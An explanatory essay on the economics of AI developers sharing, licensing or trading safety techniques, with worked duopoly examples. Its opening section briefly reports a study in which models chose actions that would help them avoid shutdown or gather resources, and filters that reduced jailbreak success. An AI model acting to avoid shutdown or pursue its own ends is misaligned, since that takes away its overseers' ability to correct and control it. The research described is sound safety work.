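# Whether AI developers should share safety techniques with competitors: incentives and spillovers

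## What a developer shares, and what it gains and loses

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models and sell access to them, often to the same customers. They also pay for research aimed at preventing those models from doing harm, which can range from giving a traveller wrong legal advice to helping someone build a weapon. When the research works, competitors could use the result too, and the developer must decide whether to keep it private, publish it, sell it or trade it.

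Firms in other industries face a similar choice when they find a cheaper way to make something and a competitor asks to license it. AI complicates this choice in two ways. First, a disaster at one developer may hurt the others, so a developer can have a selfish reason to make its competitor safer. Second, many of the people an AI system could harm are not customers of the company that built it.

### Safety techniques

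A safety technique is a method that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Some techniques change how a developer trains a model. Others test the model, monitor it in use or protect it from theft.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests a training method that changes the text from which a language model first learns. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) from scratch, and made about 1% of the training text synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when much is at stake. They then gave the models written scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI system avoid shutdown, gather resources or otherwise serve its own ends. The added documents reduced the share of such choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had written no matching documents.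 Average scores on seven ability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. The team published its models, data and tests, so any developer can copy the method, though not to win customers. The models were small by commercial standards, and the drop in ability scores could be different for large ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a safety technique that turned out to make models far easier to use. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Jan Leike reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people on average preferred a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to the plain GPT-3 model, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. A developer that shared RLHF with a competitor would therefore have helped it make a better product.

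Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. A widely known tool for running them is Inspect, a software framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes how an international network of government safety institutes used Inspect and a Singaporean counterpart, Moonshot, in a pilot round of joint testing. The framework itself gives a competitor little, but the methods testers run on it can give more, because finding out the worst a model could do requires getting its best performance. The instruction to "think step by step" is useful in evaluations for that reason, and some developers now include it in their products' standing instructions.

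Anthropic monitors its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users send and what the models send back. It trains the filters on synthetic examples that it generates from a written list of what is and is not allowed. *Exstill* (2026) summarises Anthropic's evaluation, in which the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. Such filters would not make a competitor's model more capable, but they might make it cheaper to run if the competitor was already paying for worse filters.

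Security practices mainly protect a model's weights, the file of learned parameters, because anyone who copies that file can run the model. One common practice is to divide authority inside the company so that no single employee can copy or release the weights. Of these examples, this practice does the least for a competitor's product, because it protects the competitor's model from theft but customers would hardly notice the difference.

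### Ways to share

Publishing a technique costs little and reaches everyone, including people with bad intentions, and the developer cannot take it back. Private exchange keeps the audience small. OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A licence lets another firm use a technique for a fee. Companies already sell monitoring software, such as Lakera Guard and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, though a filter is easier to sell to a business that deploys chatbots than to a direct competitor.

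In joint research, firms split the work and the cost from the start, so none of them has to give away a technique it developed alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) proposed collaboration on shared research and engineering problems as one way to reduce the competitive pressure on companies to develop faster and less carefully.

How much a developer risks by collaborating depends on the practice. Risk assessments, outside audits, background checks on staff and the division of duties carry relatively little risk, because a competitor learns little from them about how a model works. The same is probably true of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Evaluations carry more risk, since a test for a dangerous ability can alert a competitor to one that is commercially valuable. Alignment techniques, the methods that make a model pursue what its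 developer intends, also carry more risk because they are hard to separate from methods that make the model more capable.

Security and incident reporting are harder to classify. The details of a company's defences are sensitive, yet most leading developers would gain from better protection against espionage. An accident report helps others avoid the same accident, but it may expose the company to lawsuits or reveal what its system can do. All of these assessments are judgements rather than measurements. Apart from red teaming, the practices that are safest to share are mostly those expected to improve safety less.

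The same pattern turns up between states. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* takes the United States and China as its case and looks at four risks of cooperation:

- it could push forward what AI can do everywhere;
- it could help the rival more than oneself;
- it could expose sensitive information;
- it could give the rival an opening for sabotage.

The paper rates research on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) and shared protocols as easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols rate well because they mostly consist of what all parties already know, so a rival would learn little from them. The ranking concerns governments, and companies worry less about sabotage and more about market share, but companies face the same risks of helping a rival and exposing secrets.

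### Four terms

A spillover is a benefit of one firm's research that others get without paying for it. For example, Anthropic described its filters publicly, and according to *Exstill*, the open filters that others have built follow the same pattern. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents one with its own written constitution and weights that anyone can download. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that spillovers are especially common with intangible assets such as algorithms. Developers also have to pay for exploratory research before anyone knows whether it will work. The paper concludes that competing developers probably do too little exploratory safety research.

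A public good is something that one party can use without using it up, and that others cannot be kept from using. Any safety technique meets the first condition, because many companies can run the same training method at once, but it meets the second only once it is publicly known. A developer that publishes its method therefore turns private property into a public good and gives up the chance to charge for it.

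The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that a developer accepts to make a system safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses the term in an economic model of competing developers. Leike, who calls it an "alignment tax", separates three forms. A performance tax makes the model worse at something, and can be expressed as the extra computation needed to restore its earlier performance. If a model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the cost of researchers, computing and human feedback. For InstructGPT, Leike roughly guesses that this was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. The third form is delay. The training steps that turned GPT-3 into a usable assistant took OpenAI about nine months at first and about three months later on.

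Leike argues that in a competitive market, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive because customers can switch easily. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He adds that the products also differed in other ways, so the example is weak evidence.

A firm's cost position is what it costs the firm to supply a unit of AI service at a given level of safety, compared with its rivals. The leader is the firm with the lower cost or the more advanced system, and the laggard is the firm behind it. A safety technique can change a firm's cost position. The first version of Anthropic's filters raised computing costs by 23.7%, and the next version raised them by about 1%, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. If Anthropic gave the new version to a competitor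 whose filters were as expensive as the old ones, the competitor's computing cost per answer would fall by about 18%. If the competitor had been running no filters, its cost would rise by about 1%.

A standard model of competition shows why a rival's costs matter. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies firms that build products on a language model and counts the cost of safety accidents as part of each firm's unit cost. Each firm decides how much to produce, and prices follow from the total. With two firms, firm *i* sells to each customer the quantity

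$$q_i = \frac{2-\gamma-2c_i+\gamma c_j}{(2-\gamma)(2+\gamma)}$$

where *c* is each firm's unit cost, including any fee it pays per unit for the model, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two products are. Profit is the square of this quantity times the number of customers. So a firm earns less when its own cost rises, and also less when its rival's cost falls. The formula gives the proportion as well: for small changes, a cut in the rival's cost hurts γ/2 times as much as an equal rise in the firm's own. That is always less than half, and close to nothing when the products hardly compete. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and leaves catastrophes out, and its competing firms are customers of an AI developer. Applying it to competition between the developers themselves is an extension, though a natural one.

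### Gains and losses for the developer

Four quantities decide whether sharing pays. The developer that shares receives a payment, *P*, which may be zero. It also gets its own benefit from having a safer rival, *B*. Against these it loses *L*, the profit that goes to a stronger rival, and *T*, the cost of the transfer. Sharing serves the developer when

$$P + B > L + T$$

The payment can be a single fee, a royalty on each unit sold or, in a trade, another technique. The benefit *B* exists because all developers share some risks, even though a firm does not usually gain when a competitor's product improves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a growing family of models in which several racing firms face such a hazard. If a rival's accident would be a disaster for everyone, a developer has reason to help prevent it, even unpaid.

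The lost profit *L* depends on what the technique does for the rival. It is large for something like RLHF, which improves the product, or for a cheap filter that replaces a rival's more expensive one. It may be close to zero for a security practice. If a technique only raises the rival's costs, that increase would not reduce the sharer's profit, but the rival would need some other reason to adopt the technique.

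The cost of transfer, *T*, includes the engineers' time spent making a method work on somebody else's system and whatever else the recipient learns along the way. Developers worry about revealing this extra information even to parties that are not competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with talks between the companies and outside evaluators, who say the companies fear that evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals. One proposal under discussion would bar an evaluator from working inside two laboratories at the same time. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that what the companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with what an outsider needs to know to judge a model's risk. If so, a developer will often find it hard to share only its safety knowledge.

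### Two meanings of "should"

Whether a developer *should* share a technique can mean two things: whether sharing is good for the developer, or whether it is good for society. Society's account has more entries. It includes the rival's gain before any payment, *R*, the gain to customers, *C*, and the gain to bystanders, *E*, who may be harmed by an AI system without ever having used one. Sharing is good for society when

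$$R + C + E + B > L + T$$

The payment cancels out, because one firm receives what the other pays. Any of the gains can be negative. If a technique lets a careless rival release a powerful system sooner, bystanders may be worse off even though both firms and all their customers are pleased.

The more common worry is that a developer keeps to itself something that others badly need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little reason to reduce them. Tsoy finds that a company that supplies a model to other firms may also invest too little in safety, because the fees it can negotiate do not cover all the value that its safety work creates.

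The gap is probably widest for rare disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a developer gains an edge over its competitors by reducing frequent, visible errors, such as invented facts, but is not reliably rewarded for work against catastrophic risks. On the four-part account, such work may therefore earn little in licence fees, but a developer also gives up less of its advantage by sharing it.

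Leike writes that "we ought to share alignment research progress freely" because everyone benefits when AI is better aligned with humanity. It is plausible that sharing most techniques benefits society. But sharing might not benefit the developer, given Leike's remarks on how easily customers switch.

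## Selling a finished technique to a rival

A licence fee can make up for the profit a developer loses when it strengthens a competitor. Whether any fee is high enough depends largely on how much higher the competitor's costs are. The two firms can find a price that suits both if the gap is moderate, but the developer may prefer to keep its rival weak if the gap is very large.

Ex post licensing takes place after the research, when the technique works and the developer has paid for it, so the two firms have only the terms left to negotiate. The license creates a gain for them to divide because the laggard replaces a worse method with a better one. Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, distinguish this gain from the research spending that an earlier deal could save.

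### A market with two firms

The following market is the author's illustration, with invented numbers. Two AI developers sell the same service. Each decides how much to supply, and the price is 100 minus the total. A firm with unit cost $c_i$, facing a rival with unit cost $c_j$, earns

$$\pi_i=\left(\frac{100-2c_i+c_j}{3}\right)^2$$

The expression in brackets is the number of units the firm sells, and the unit cost again includes what accidents cost the firm. The formula is Tsoy's for two firms with identical products, on a scale of 100 instead of 1, in a model economists call Cournot competition. A technique such as RLHF makes a product better rather than cheaper, but Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) point out in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* that improving quality can be mathematically equivalent to reducing cost in this kind of market. The equivalence holds if customers value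 a better unit as they would a larger quantity of the ordinary one.

The leader's cost is 20, and its technique would bring the laggard's cost down to 20 as well.

| Situation | Leader sells | Laggard sells | Price | Leader earns | Laggard earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, laggard's cost is 40 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 53.3 | 1,111 | 178 |
| No deal, laggard's cost is 55 | 38.3 | 3.3 | 58.3 | 1,469 | 11 |
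| Both firms use the technique, before any fee | 26.7 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 711 | 711 |

If the laggard's cost starts at 40, it gains 533 from the technique and the leader loses 400, so any fixed fee between those figures leaves both firms better off. If the laggard's cost starts at 55, it gains 700 but the leader loses 758. No fixed fee works in that case, because the most the laggard would pay is 58 less than the least the leader would accept.

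The limit lies at a cost gap of 32. Write *g* for the gap, so that the laggard's cost is 20 + *g*. Without a deal, the leader sells (80 + *g*)/3 units and the laggard sells (80 − 2*g*)/3. With the technique, each sells 80/3. Squaring these quantities and subtracting gives the change in the firms' joint profit:

$$\frac{2\cdot 80^2-(80+g)^2-(80-2g)^2}{9}=\frac{5g\,(32-g)}{9}$$

A fixed-fee deal raises the two firms' combined profit when the gap is below 32, and raises it most when the gap is 16. Between 32 and 40, the laggard is still in business but too weak for such a deal. At a gap of 40, it can no longer sell anything.

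The limit exists because a leader with a very weak rival is close to being a monopolist, and two equal competitors together earn less than one monopolist does. The deal that fails would have lowered the price from 58.3 to 46.7 and raised customers' surplus, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay, by 554. The firms would have lost 58 between them, so society would have gained about 496 before counting any harm the technique prevents.

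### A fee for each unit

A royalty can make the deal with the laggard whose cost is 55 worthwhile for both firms. Suppose the leader charges 35 for each unit the laggard sells. The technique cuts the laggard's own cost to 20, but the royalty brings its cost per unit back to 55. It therefore sells 3.3 units, as before, and the price stays at 58.3. The leader keeps its profit of 1,469 and collects about 117 in royalties. The laggard gains nothing at a royalty of 35, but at 34 it gains about 5 and the leader gains about 111.

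The leader would also prefer a royalty when the laggard's cost is 40. A fixed fee could raise its profit by at most 133, whereas a royalty of 20 raises it by 267. This is because the patent holder keeps its cost advantage under a royalty but competes with its rival as an equal under a fixed fee, as Wang (1998) explains in *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model*. Wang's result applies to innovations that are not drastic, meaning that a rival can stay in the market without them. In the example, an innovation is not drastic if the cost gap is below 40.

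Customers would prefer the fixed fee because it lowers the price and the royalty does not. A royalty of 35 on an ordinary cost saving would therefore give them nothing. With a safety technique, the same royalty still leaves output and prices unchanged, but the laggard's service causes less harm because it now uses the technique. A regulator concerned mainly with accidents could reasonably welcome a royalty deal that would disappoint a competition authority.

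How much such a deal improves safety depends on the type of harm. If accidents rise in proportion to sales, making 3.3 of 41.7 units safer has little effect. If the danger is a single catastrophe, a lagging developer with few customers might be as likely to cause it as one with many.

A high royalty can also leave the laggard with no reason to keep using the technique, for example if it pays 35 per unit and saves only 35. To collect the royalty, the leader would have to count the units on which the laggard uses the technique, which it cannot do if it cannot observe that use.

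An inventor from outside the industry has no sales to protect, which reverses the comparison between fixed fees and royalties. *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* finds that when an outsider licenses a cost-saving invention to competing producers, a fixed fee is better than a royalty for both the inventor and consumers. The inventor licenses to a single producer only if the invention is drastic. An independent company that sells monitoring software is in roughly this position, but it would probably still sell to too few firms. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *How to License Intangible Property*, find that a research laboratory selling to competitors typically has too little incentive to spread its innovation, though it may have too much incentive to develop one.

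A leader may also prefer a fixed fee if it cannot supply many customers itself. *Patent Licensing and Capacity in a Cournot Model* (Colombo, Filippini and Sen, 2022) finds that a patent holder prefers a fixed fee when its own capacity is small and a royalty when it is large. The same is true in the example if the leader has so few chips that it can supply only 10 units and the laggard's cost is again 55. Sharing the technique now costs the leader 175 and brings the laggard 919, so a fixed fee can leave the leader up to 744 better off, while a royalty of 35 would bring it 613. A developer short of computing power therefore has less to lose by selling a technique than its technical lead would suggest.

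### Unequal rivals, and more than two of them

The standard analysis of this problem is Katz and Shapiro's *On the Licensing of Innovations* (1985). In its model, two firms, whose costs may differ, compete to develop an innovation. The winner can then license it to the other for a fixed fee before both sell their products. Firms do not license major innovations, but equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. In the example, a major innovation is one that opens a gap of more than 32.

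According to the paper, if at least one of the two firms would refuse to license the innovation to the other, such a firm will obtain it and keep it to itself. This is presumably because exclusive use is worth more to that firm than the innovation is to a rival that would license it out. The prospect of licensing can even reduce the reward for innovating, if the licensee can bargain for most of the gains.

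Katz and Shapiro find that licensing some innovations is bad for both the firms and society. This can happen when a technique helps only a little. In the example, if it cuts the laggard's cost from 55 to 50, the firms jointly lose 92 and customers gain 71. The total falls because the laggard's extra units, which still cost 50 each, partly replace units that the leader would have made for 20. This calculation leaves out any harm to bystanders, so a safety technique could still be worth sharing.

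Customers would often benefit most from the spread of major innovations. In *Optimal Licensing Policy in Differentiated Industries*, Erkal (2004) studies producers whose goods differ and finds that licensing deals for drastic innovations are always socially desirable. A leader can therefore benefit from refusing to license its largest advances even though the refusal harms everyone else.

A leader is less likely to refuse to license its technology when the market has more than two firms. *Choosing a Licensee from Heterogeneous Rivals* (Creane, Ko and Konishi, 2012) studies a leader that licenses its technology to one rival, lowering that rival's cost to its own. If at least three firms remain afterwards, the two partners' joint profit always rises. The proof requires that the demand curve is straight or bends outwards.

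If the laggard's cost is again 55 but the example includes a third firm with a cost of 46, the deal that failed before can benefit both the leader and the laggard. The leader now loses 540 by sharing and the laggard gains 702, so both would profit at a fixed fee of 600. The leader loses less because the third firm had already weakened its near-monopoly. Part of the laggard's gain also comes at the expense of the third firm, whose profit falls from 86 to almost nothing.

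Several companies develop advanced AI, so a market with three or more firms may be a better guide than one with two. But sharing is attractive there partly because it takes profit from a competitor outside the deal, and that competitor could be a careful one. Creane and colleagues also find that in such a market, a profitable licence can reduce the total gain to firms and customers. This can happen when both partners are inefficient and have similar costs, but not when the most efficient firm licenses its full technology.

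A leader also gains less by refusing to sell if the laggard can get a similar technique from someone else. Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, find that competition among the owners of technology leads firms to license. In the example, if another supplier were certain to bring the laggard's cost down from 55 to 20, the leader would lose its 758 whatever it did, so it might as well collect the fee itself. A developer whose own filter is similar to an open one such as HaloGuard is in roughly this position.

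### Two models of AI markets

Tsoy and Konstantinov use the same model of competition to study whether rivals would pool their training data. Each firm's unit cost depends on the number of data points, *n*, that it can use:

$$c(n)=a+\frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

Here *a* is the cost with a perfect model, *b* is the excess cost that data can remove, and β, between 0 and 1, is lower for harder learning tasks. The firms' data come from the same source, training costs are negligible, and sharing data is legal. The firms don't pay each other, so all a firm receives for sharing its data is the other firm's data.

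In the simplest case, two firms pool either all their data or none, and they pool only if both expect to earn more. For almost identical products and the easiest task (β = 1), the paper's condition implies that a firm will agree only if its rival holds at least 41% of the combined data, so a firm with more than 59% would refuse. If the products are less alike (γ = 0.5), the rival needs only 33%. Harder tasks also lower the threshold, but never below about 38% when the products are almost identical. If the firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the threshold for almost identical products approaches 50%, so in practice only firms with equal amounts of data would share.

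The paper then lets two firms bargain over how much each hands over. The smaller firm always shares all its data. For fairly similar products (γ = 0.8) and β = 1, the formula for the larger firm gives roughly these results:

- a firm with as much data as its rival shares all of it;
- a firm with twice as much shares 16%;
- a firm with four times as much shares 2%.

In simulations with three and four firms, repeated 10,000 times for each setting, the groups that share data also become smaller as products become more alike or the task becomes easier.

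These results apply best to safety data, such as a collection of jailbreaks or examples for training a filter. They apply less well to a training method, because a developer can hand over 2% of a dataset but can hardly divide an idea that way. The larger firm's refusal also depends on there being no payment. If firms could offer a fee as well as data, some of the failed exchanges would probably succeed.

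Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) reach a more optimistic result in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, where firms compete on the quality of their models, not on price. Customers are more likely to choose a firm with a more precise model, and they buy if the offer suits them. A firm's profit is its share of visitors multiplied by its precision, which is the chance that a visitor buys. The paper proves that as long as no firm has received all the data, some further exchange would leave every firm better off.

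One such arrangement raises every firm's precision by the same percentage. Suppose the leader sells to 40% of its visitors and the laggard to 20%. If the pooled data lift the leader to 50%, the laggard receives just enough data to reach 25%. The ratio of the leader's visitors to the laggard's stays the same, and each firm's profit rises by at least a quarter. In a test on data from a hotel recommendation system, the gains were larger when the prediction task was harder and when the firms started with similar amounts of data.

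The two papers differ mainly over who receives the benefit of better models. In Cournot competition, improvements lower prices and customers take part of the gain, so the firms can lose jointly. Without prices, the firms keep all of it. Companies that sell AI services do set prices, so Tsoy and Konstantinov's model probably fits paid products better, and Colin-Mourre and colleagues' model free ones. The equal-gain arrangement protects the leader's position by giving the laggard less than the leader could have given, so when the technique improves safety, the laggard's system is left less safe than it could be.

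In Tsoy's model, the seller does not compete with its buyers, which might be travel agencies that use a language model in a customer-service chatbot. The provider of the model first chooses how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can add safety training of its own before they all compete. Accidents cost the firms money through fines and lost reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly. A firm's unit cost, before the fee, is

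$$c_i=a+\frac{b}{(k_i+n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the provider's safety data, $k_i$ is the firm's own, and ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects that the provider's data fit the firm's task less well. The main analysis assumes that all the firms have the same costs and that access to the model does not drive any of them out of business.

In this market, competition makes firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each firm gains partly at its rivals' expense. With two firms and almost identical products, a small cut in unit cost is worth twice as much to the firm that achieves it as to the industry. Even so, spending never exceeds what would be best for the industry and its customers together when there are only two firms, though it can when three or more firms sell similar products. This comparison leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents.

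The provider may still invest too little, as explained earlier, and how much it invests depends partly on how it charges. With equal bargaining power between the provider and the firms, a provider that charges a subscription keeps half of each firm's gain from using the model. A provider that charges by the token (the small unit of text in which providers measure use) keeps about 42% when there are two firms with fairly similar products (γ = 0.8). Subscriptions therefore give the provider higher profits and a stronger reason to invest in safety. This agrees with the older result that an outside inventor does better with a fixed fee.

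Some of the provider's work only replaces work by its customers. As long as the firms still do some safety training of their own, they cut it back by as much as the provider's training helps them, so the final level of safety does not change. Safety rises only once the provider does so much that the firms stop their own training.

Large AI developers are providers in this sense, but they also compete with one another. In an extension of the model where several providers compete for the same firms, fees fall while safety investment stays the same. However, each provider in that extension improves only its own AI model, and none sells a technique to another. The two-firm market is therefore a better guide to sales between developers, and in that market the seller could lose some of its own profits.

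### Where a safety technique differs from a cost saving

A cheaper way of running a model saves money for any firm that uses it, but a safety technique saves a firm money only if the firm would otherwise have paid for the accidents it prevents. A laggard that expects no fines, lawsuits or lost customers would therefore pay little or nothing for a licence, however much damage its system does.

Making firms liable for accidents increases what they would pay for safety, but it does not always make a sale easier. Suppose the laggard's cost in the example is 40, and a new law makes it pay 15 more per unit for accidents that the technique would prevent, raising its cost to 55. The technique is now worth 700 to the laggard instead of 533, but the leader's loss from sharing rises from 400 to 758 because the law has increased its competitive advantage. The most the laggard would pay no longer covers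 that loss, so the fixed-fee deal fails. A royalty would still work, and so would a fixed fee if the leader gained at least 59 from the lower risk of a disaster at its rival.

Tsoy examines liability between a provider and its customers. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the customer firms to the provider, safety does not change, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. Adding liability increases safety training if training can prevent most accidents. If it cannot, the extra cost mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and safety investment can fall.

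Some safety techniques raise costs, as when a developer adds its first filter. Suppose both firms in the example have a cost of 20, and a technique would raise the laggard's cost to 21. Adopting it would reduce the laggard's profit by 35 and increase the leader's by 18, because the leader would face a slightly weaker rival. Even if the leader gave the technique away and paid the laggard 18 to adopt it, the laggard would refuse unless the law or its customers demanded the technique.

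## Agreeing before the research is done

A laggard that tries to develop its own safety technique may spend most of its money rediscovering one that the leader already has. Both firms can therefore gain by agreeing on a licence before the laggard starts. Economists call this ex ante licensing, even if the leader's technique already exists, because the laggard has not yet paid for its own research.

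Such a deal saves the firms money but could leave everyone else less safe, because the laggard might have found a different method that still worked when the leader's failed.

### How licensing changes the amount of research

In Gallini and Winter's model, two competing firms can license techniques both before and after research. They start with known production costs, and the firm with the better technique can license it immediately. Each firm then decides whether to pay for research, and they can license again once the results are in, before they compete for customers. Choi (1997), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing*, explains that research in this model gives a firm a new production cost at random, with odds that do not depend on its current cost, so a backward firm is as likely as an advanced one to find an excellent technique.

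Gallini and Winter find that licensing encourages research when the two firms' costs start close together and discourages it when they start far apart. Research results are random, which suggests an explanation. When costs are far apart, the higher-cost firm has the most to gain from research, since almost any result would improve on its current technique. A licence for its rival's current technique removes most of that motive. When costs are close, neither firm has much to sell the other before doing research, so an early licence cannot replace research. But a firm that makes a discovery can use it and also charge its rival a fee for it, which makes research more rewarding.

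Mukherjee and Mukherjee (2002), in *Licensing and the Incentive for Innovation*, study firms that start with equal costs and can license only after the research. One firm decides whether to do research, and the other sees that decision before making its own. The research always succeeds. In the market from the previous section, suppose both firms have a cost of 40, research would reduce it to 20, and a firm without the technique can buy it for 467, the fee that splits the gain evenly. The number of firms that do research then depends on its price:

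| Cost of research | Without licensing | With licensing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 467 | Both firms | Both firms |
| 467 to 533 | Both firms | One firm |
| 533 to 711 | One firm | One firm |
| 711 to 778 | Neither firm | One firm |
| Above 778 | Neither firm | Neither firm |

Licensing removes some duplicated research and makes some expensive research worthwhile. In Mukherjee and Mukherjee's model, licensing never makes society worse off.

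The second row of the table seems to contradict Gallini and Winter, because licensing discourages research there even though the firms start out equal. The difference may come from the assumption that research always works. If it succeeds with probability *p*, independently for each firm, the prospect of a licence changes the value of research to a firm whose rival is also doing it by

$$66.7\,p\,(1-2p)$$

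where 66.7 is each firm's half of the gain from a licence. The change is negative if success is likely and positive if *p* is below one half. When research will probably fail, a firm has less reason to rely on buying its rival's result. Much safety research is probably of this kind.

Gallini and Winter wrote about production techniques in general, so applying their result to AI safety is an inference. Their result suggests that licensing would increase safety research among leading developers with similar costs and reduce it at a developer far behind them.

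### What an early licence saves

In the author's illustration, the firms are again unequal, with the leader's cost at 20 and the laggard's at 40. The laggard can spend 200 on research that has a 50% chance of lowering its cost to 20.

If the leader sells licences only after the research is done, the laggard knows it can buy the technique for 467 if its own research fails. The research has a 50% chance of saving the laggard that fee, which is worth 233. That is more than the 200 the research costs, so the laggard does the research.

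| | Licence only afterwards | Licence agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 467, paid half the time | 333 |
| Leader's expected profit | 944 | 1,044 |
| Laggard's expected profit | 278 | 378 |
| Joint profit | 1,222 | 1,422 |

The early licence raises joint profit by the 200 that the laggard no longer spends. The fee is lower because the laggard gives up its chance of getting the technique without paying the leader. Any fee between 233 and 433 would leave both firms better off than waiting, and 333 splits the gain evenly.

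In this case, both firms end up with a cost of 20 whether the laggard's research succeeds or fails, so customers pay 46.7 either way. The research only improves the laggard's bargaining position with the leader. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, find a similar motive in established firms that face a successful newcomer. When property rights are weak, these firms do research partly to improve their position in licence negotiations.

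This gives the laggard a reason to exaggerate its research plans. A laggard that could not do the research would pay 467 under an even split, so it saves 133 if it convinces the leader that it is about to start. The leader may find the claim hard to check, and could give a discount to prevent research that was never going to happen.

An early deal can also work where a later one would fail. If the laggard's cost is 55, no fixed fee suits both firms once the research is over. Before the research, there is an even chance that the laggard will catch up without a deal. This lowers the leader's expected profit without a deal from 1,469 to 1,090, and the leader would accept any fee above 379. The laggard would pay up to 550. Together, the two firms gain 171 from the early licence.

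Customers also gain from this deal, because without it the laggard's research would fail half the time and leave the price at 58.3. The deal also guarantees that the laggard gets the safety technique, which it would otherwise get only half the time. The case for an early licence is probably strongest here, where the laggard is far behind, the leader would refuse to sell later, and the laggard's research would at best reproduce what the leader already has.

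Semiconductor firms have often made agreements this early. *Jostling for Advantage or Not* (Siebert and von Graevenitz, 2009) reports that most licensing contracts signed in the industry between 1989 and 1999 were ex ante, meaning they covered patents on future technology. Chip makers hold so many overlapping patents that each can block the others' products. They can either agree in advance to share future patents or race to collect them and negotiate afterwards.

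The study finds that stronger competition for customers makes firms more likely to agree in advance, because the race would otherwise be more intense and expensive. Greater overlap between patents makes them more likely to wait, since even the winner would need permission to use the loser's patents.

This shows that close competitors can reach early agreements, but the chip makers were mainly protecting themselves from lawsuits. They exchanged no expertise and kept doing their own research. They also had an industry roadmap that set out technological needs 15 years ahead, which helped them specify what a contract covered. A contract for a safety method that nobody has found yet would be harder to write.

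### When the laggard might have found something better

So far the laggard's research could only match the leader's technique. Suppose instead that the research costs 300 and has an even chance of cutting the laggard's cost to 10. If it works, the laggard can license the new technique to the leader, and the price falls to 40. If it fails, the laggard buys the leader's technique as before.

An early licence now stops useful research. Once the laggard has a cost of 20, the chance of lowering it to 10 is worth only 236 to the firm, less than the 300 it would have to spend on the research. The firms jointly gain 111 from the early deal, but customers lose 189 on average because they give up a 50% chance of the lower price. So the firms would sign an agreement that leaves society 78 worse off, before counting any effect on safety.

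Licensing may instead help the laggard do better research. Choi argues that innovation is cumulative and that a licensed technique can be a stepping stone to the next one. This is plausible for a method such as RLHF, which a developer learns to improve by using it. Gallini and Winter leave out this possibility by assuming that research is independent, so their model may overstate how much a licence discourages a laggard.

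The leader then worries instead that its licensee will overtake it. In Choi's model, the two firms sell in separate markets but may compete to develop the next product. The leader can hand over its best technique or an inferior version, and only the best gives the licensee a chance of developing the next product first. If the contract could specify exactly what the leader must deliver, the leader would always deliver its best technique and charge a higher fee to reflect the risk.

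A court often cannot tell which version the leader delivered, so the leader needs a financial reason to hand over the better one. A royalty can provide that reason, because a licensee with a better technique sells more. For example, if the next product is worth 1,000 and the best technique would give the licensee a one-in-five chance of winning it, delivering that technique costs the leader 200 in expected profit, so the additional royalties must be at least 200. Choi cites a senior manager at the biotechnology company Genetics Institute who said that the technology it licensed to outsiders was not its most advanced.

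Another solution is a grant-back clause, which requires the licensee to share any improvements with the licensor. Choi cites a 1983 study that found such clauses in 43% of licensing agreements. For safety techniques, a grant-back would also benefit the original developer by giving it a better method.

An early licence without such protections could harm safety. The laggard might cancel its own research, then receive an outdated filter or a training method with important details missing, and have no staff left who could spot the problem. A laggard that does its own research before buying can better judge what it is getting.

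### When duplication is insurance

The laggard's research can be useful even if its method is no better than the leader's, as long as the two methods fail in different circumstances. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this with a calculation in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A system protected by one technique that fails 1% of the time is unsafe 1% of the time. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, independently, would all fail at once in one of every ten billion cases. But if the ten always fail together, the system is unsafe 10% of the time, just as it would be with only one of them.

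The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether a second line of research is worth its cost. Suppose a firm could run both methods on the same system at no extra expense, and that an accident happens only if both fail. The second line is worth paying for when

$$p\,f\,(1-r)\,D > K$$

Here *p* is the chance that the research produces a working method, *f* is the chance that the existing method fails, and *r* is the chance that the new method also fails when the existing one does. *D* is the damage an accident would cause, and *K* is the cost of the research.

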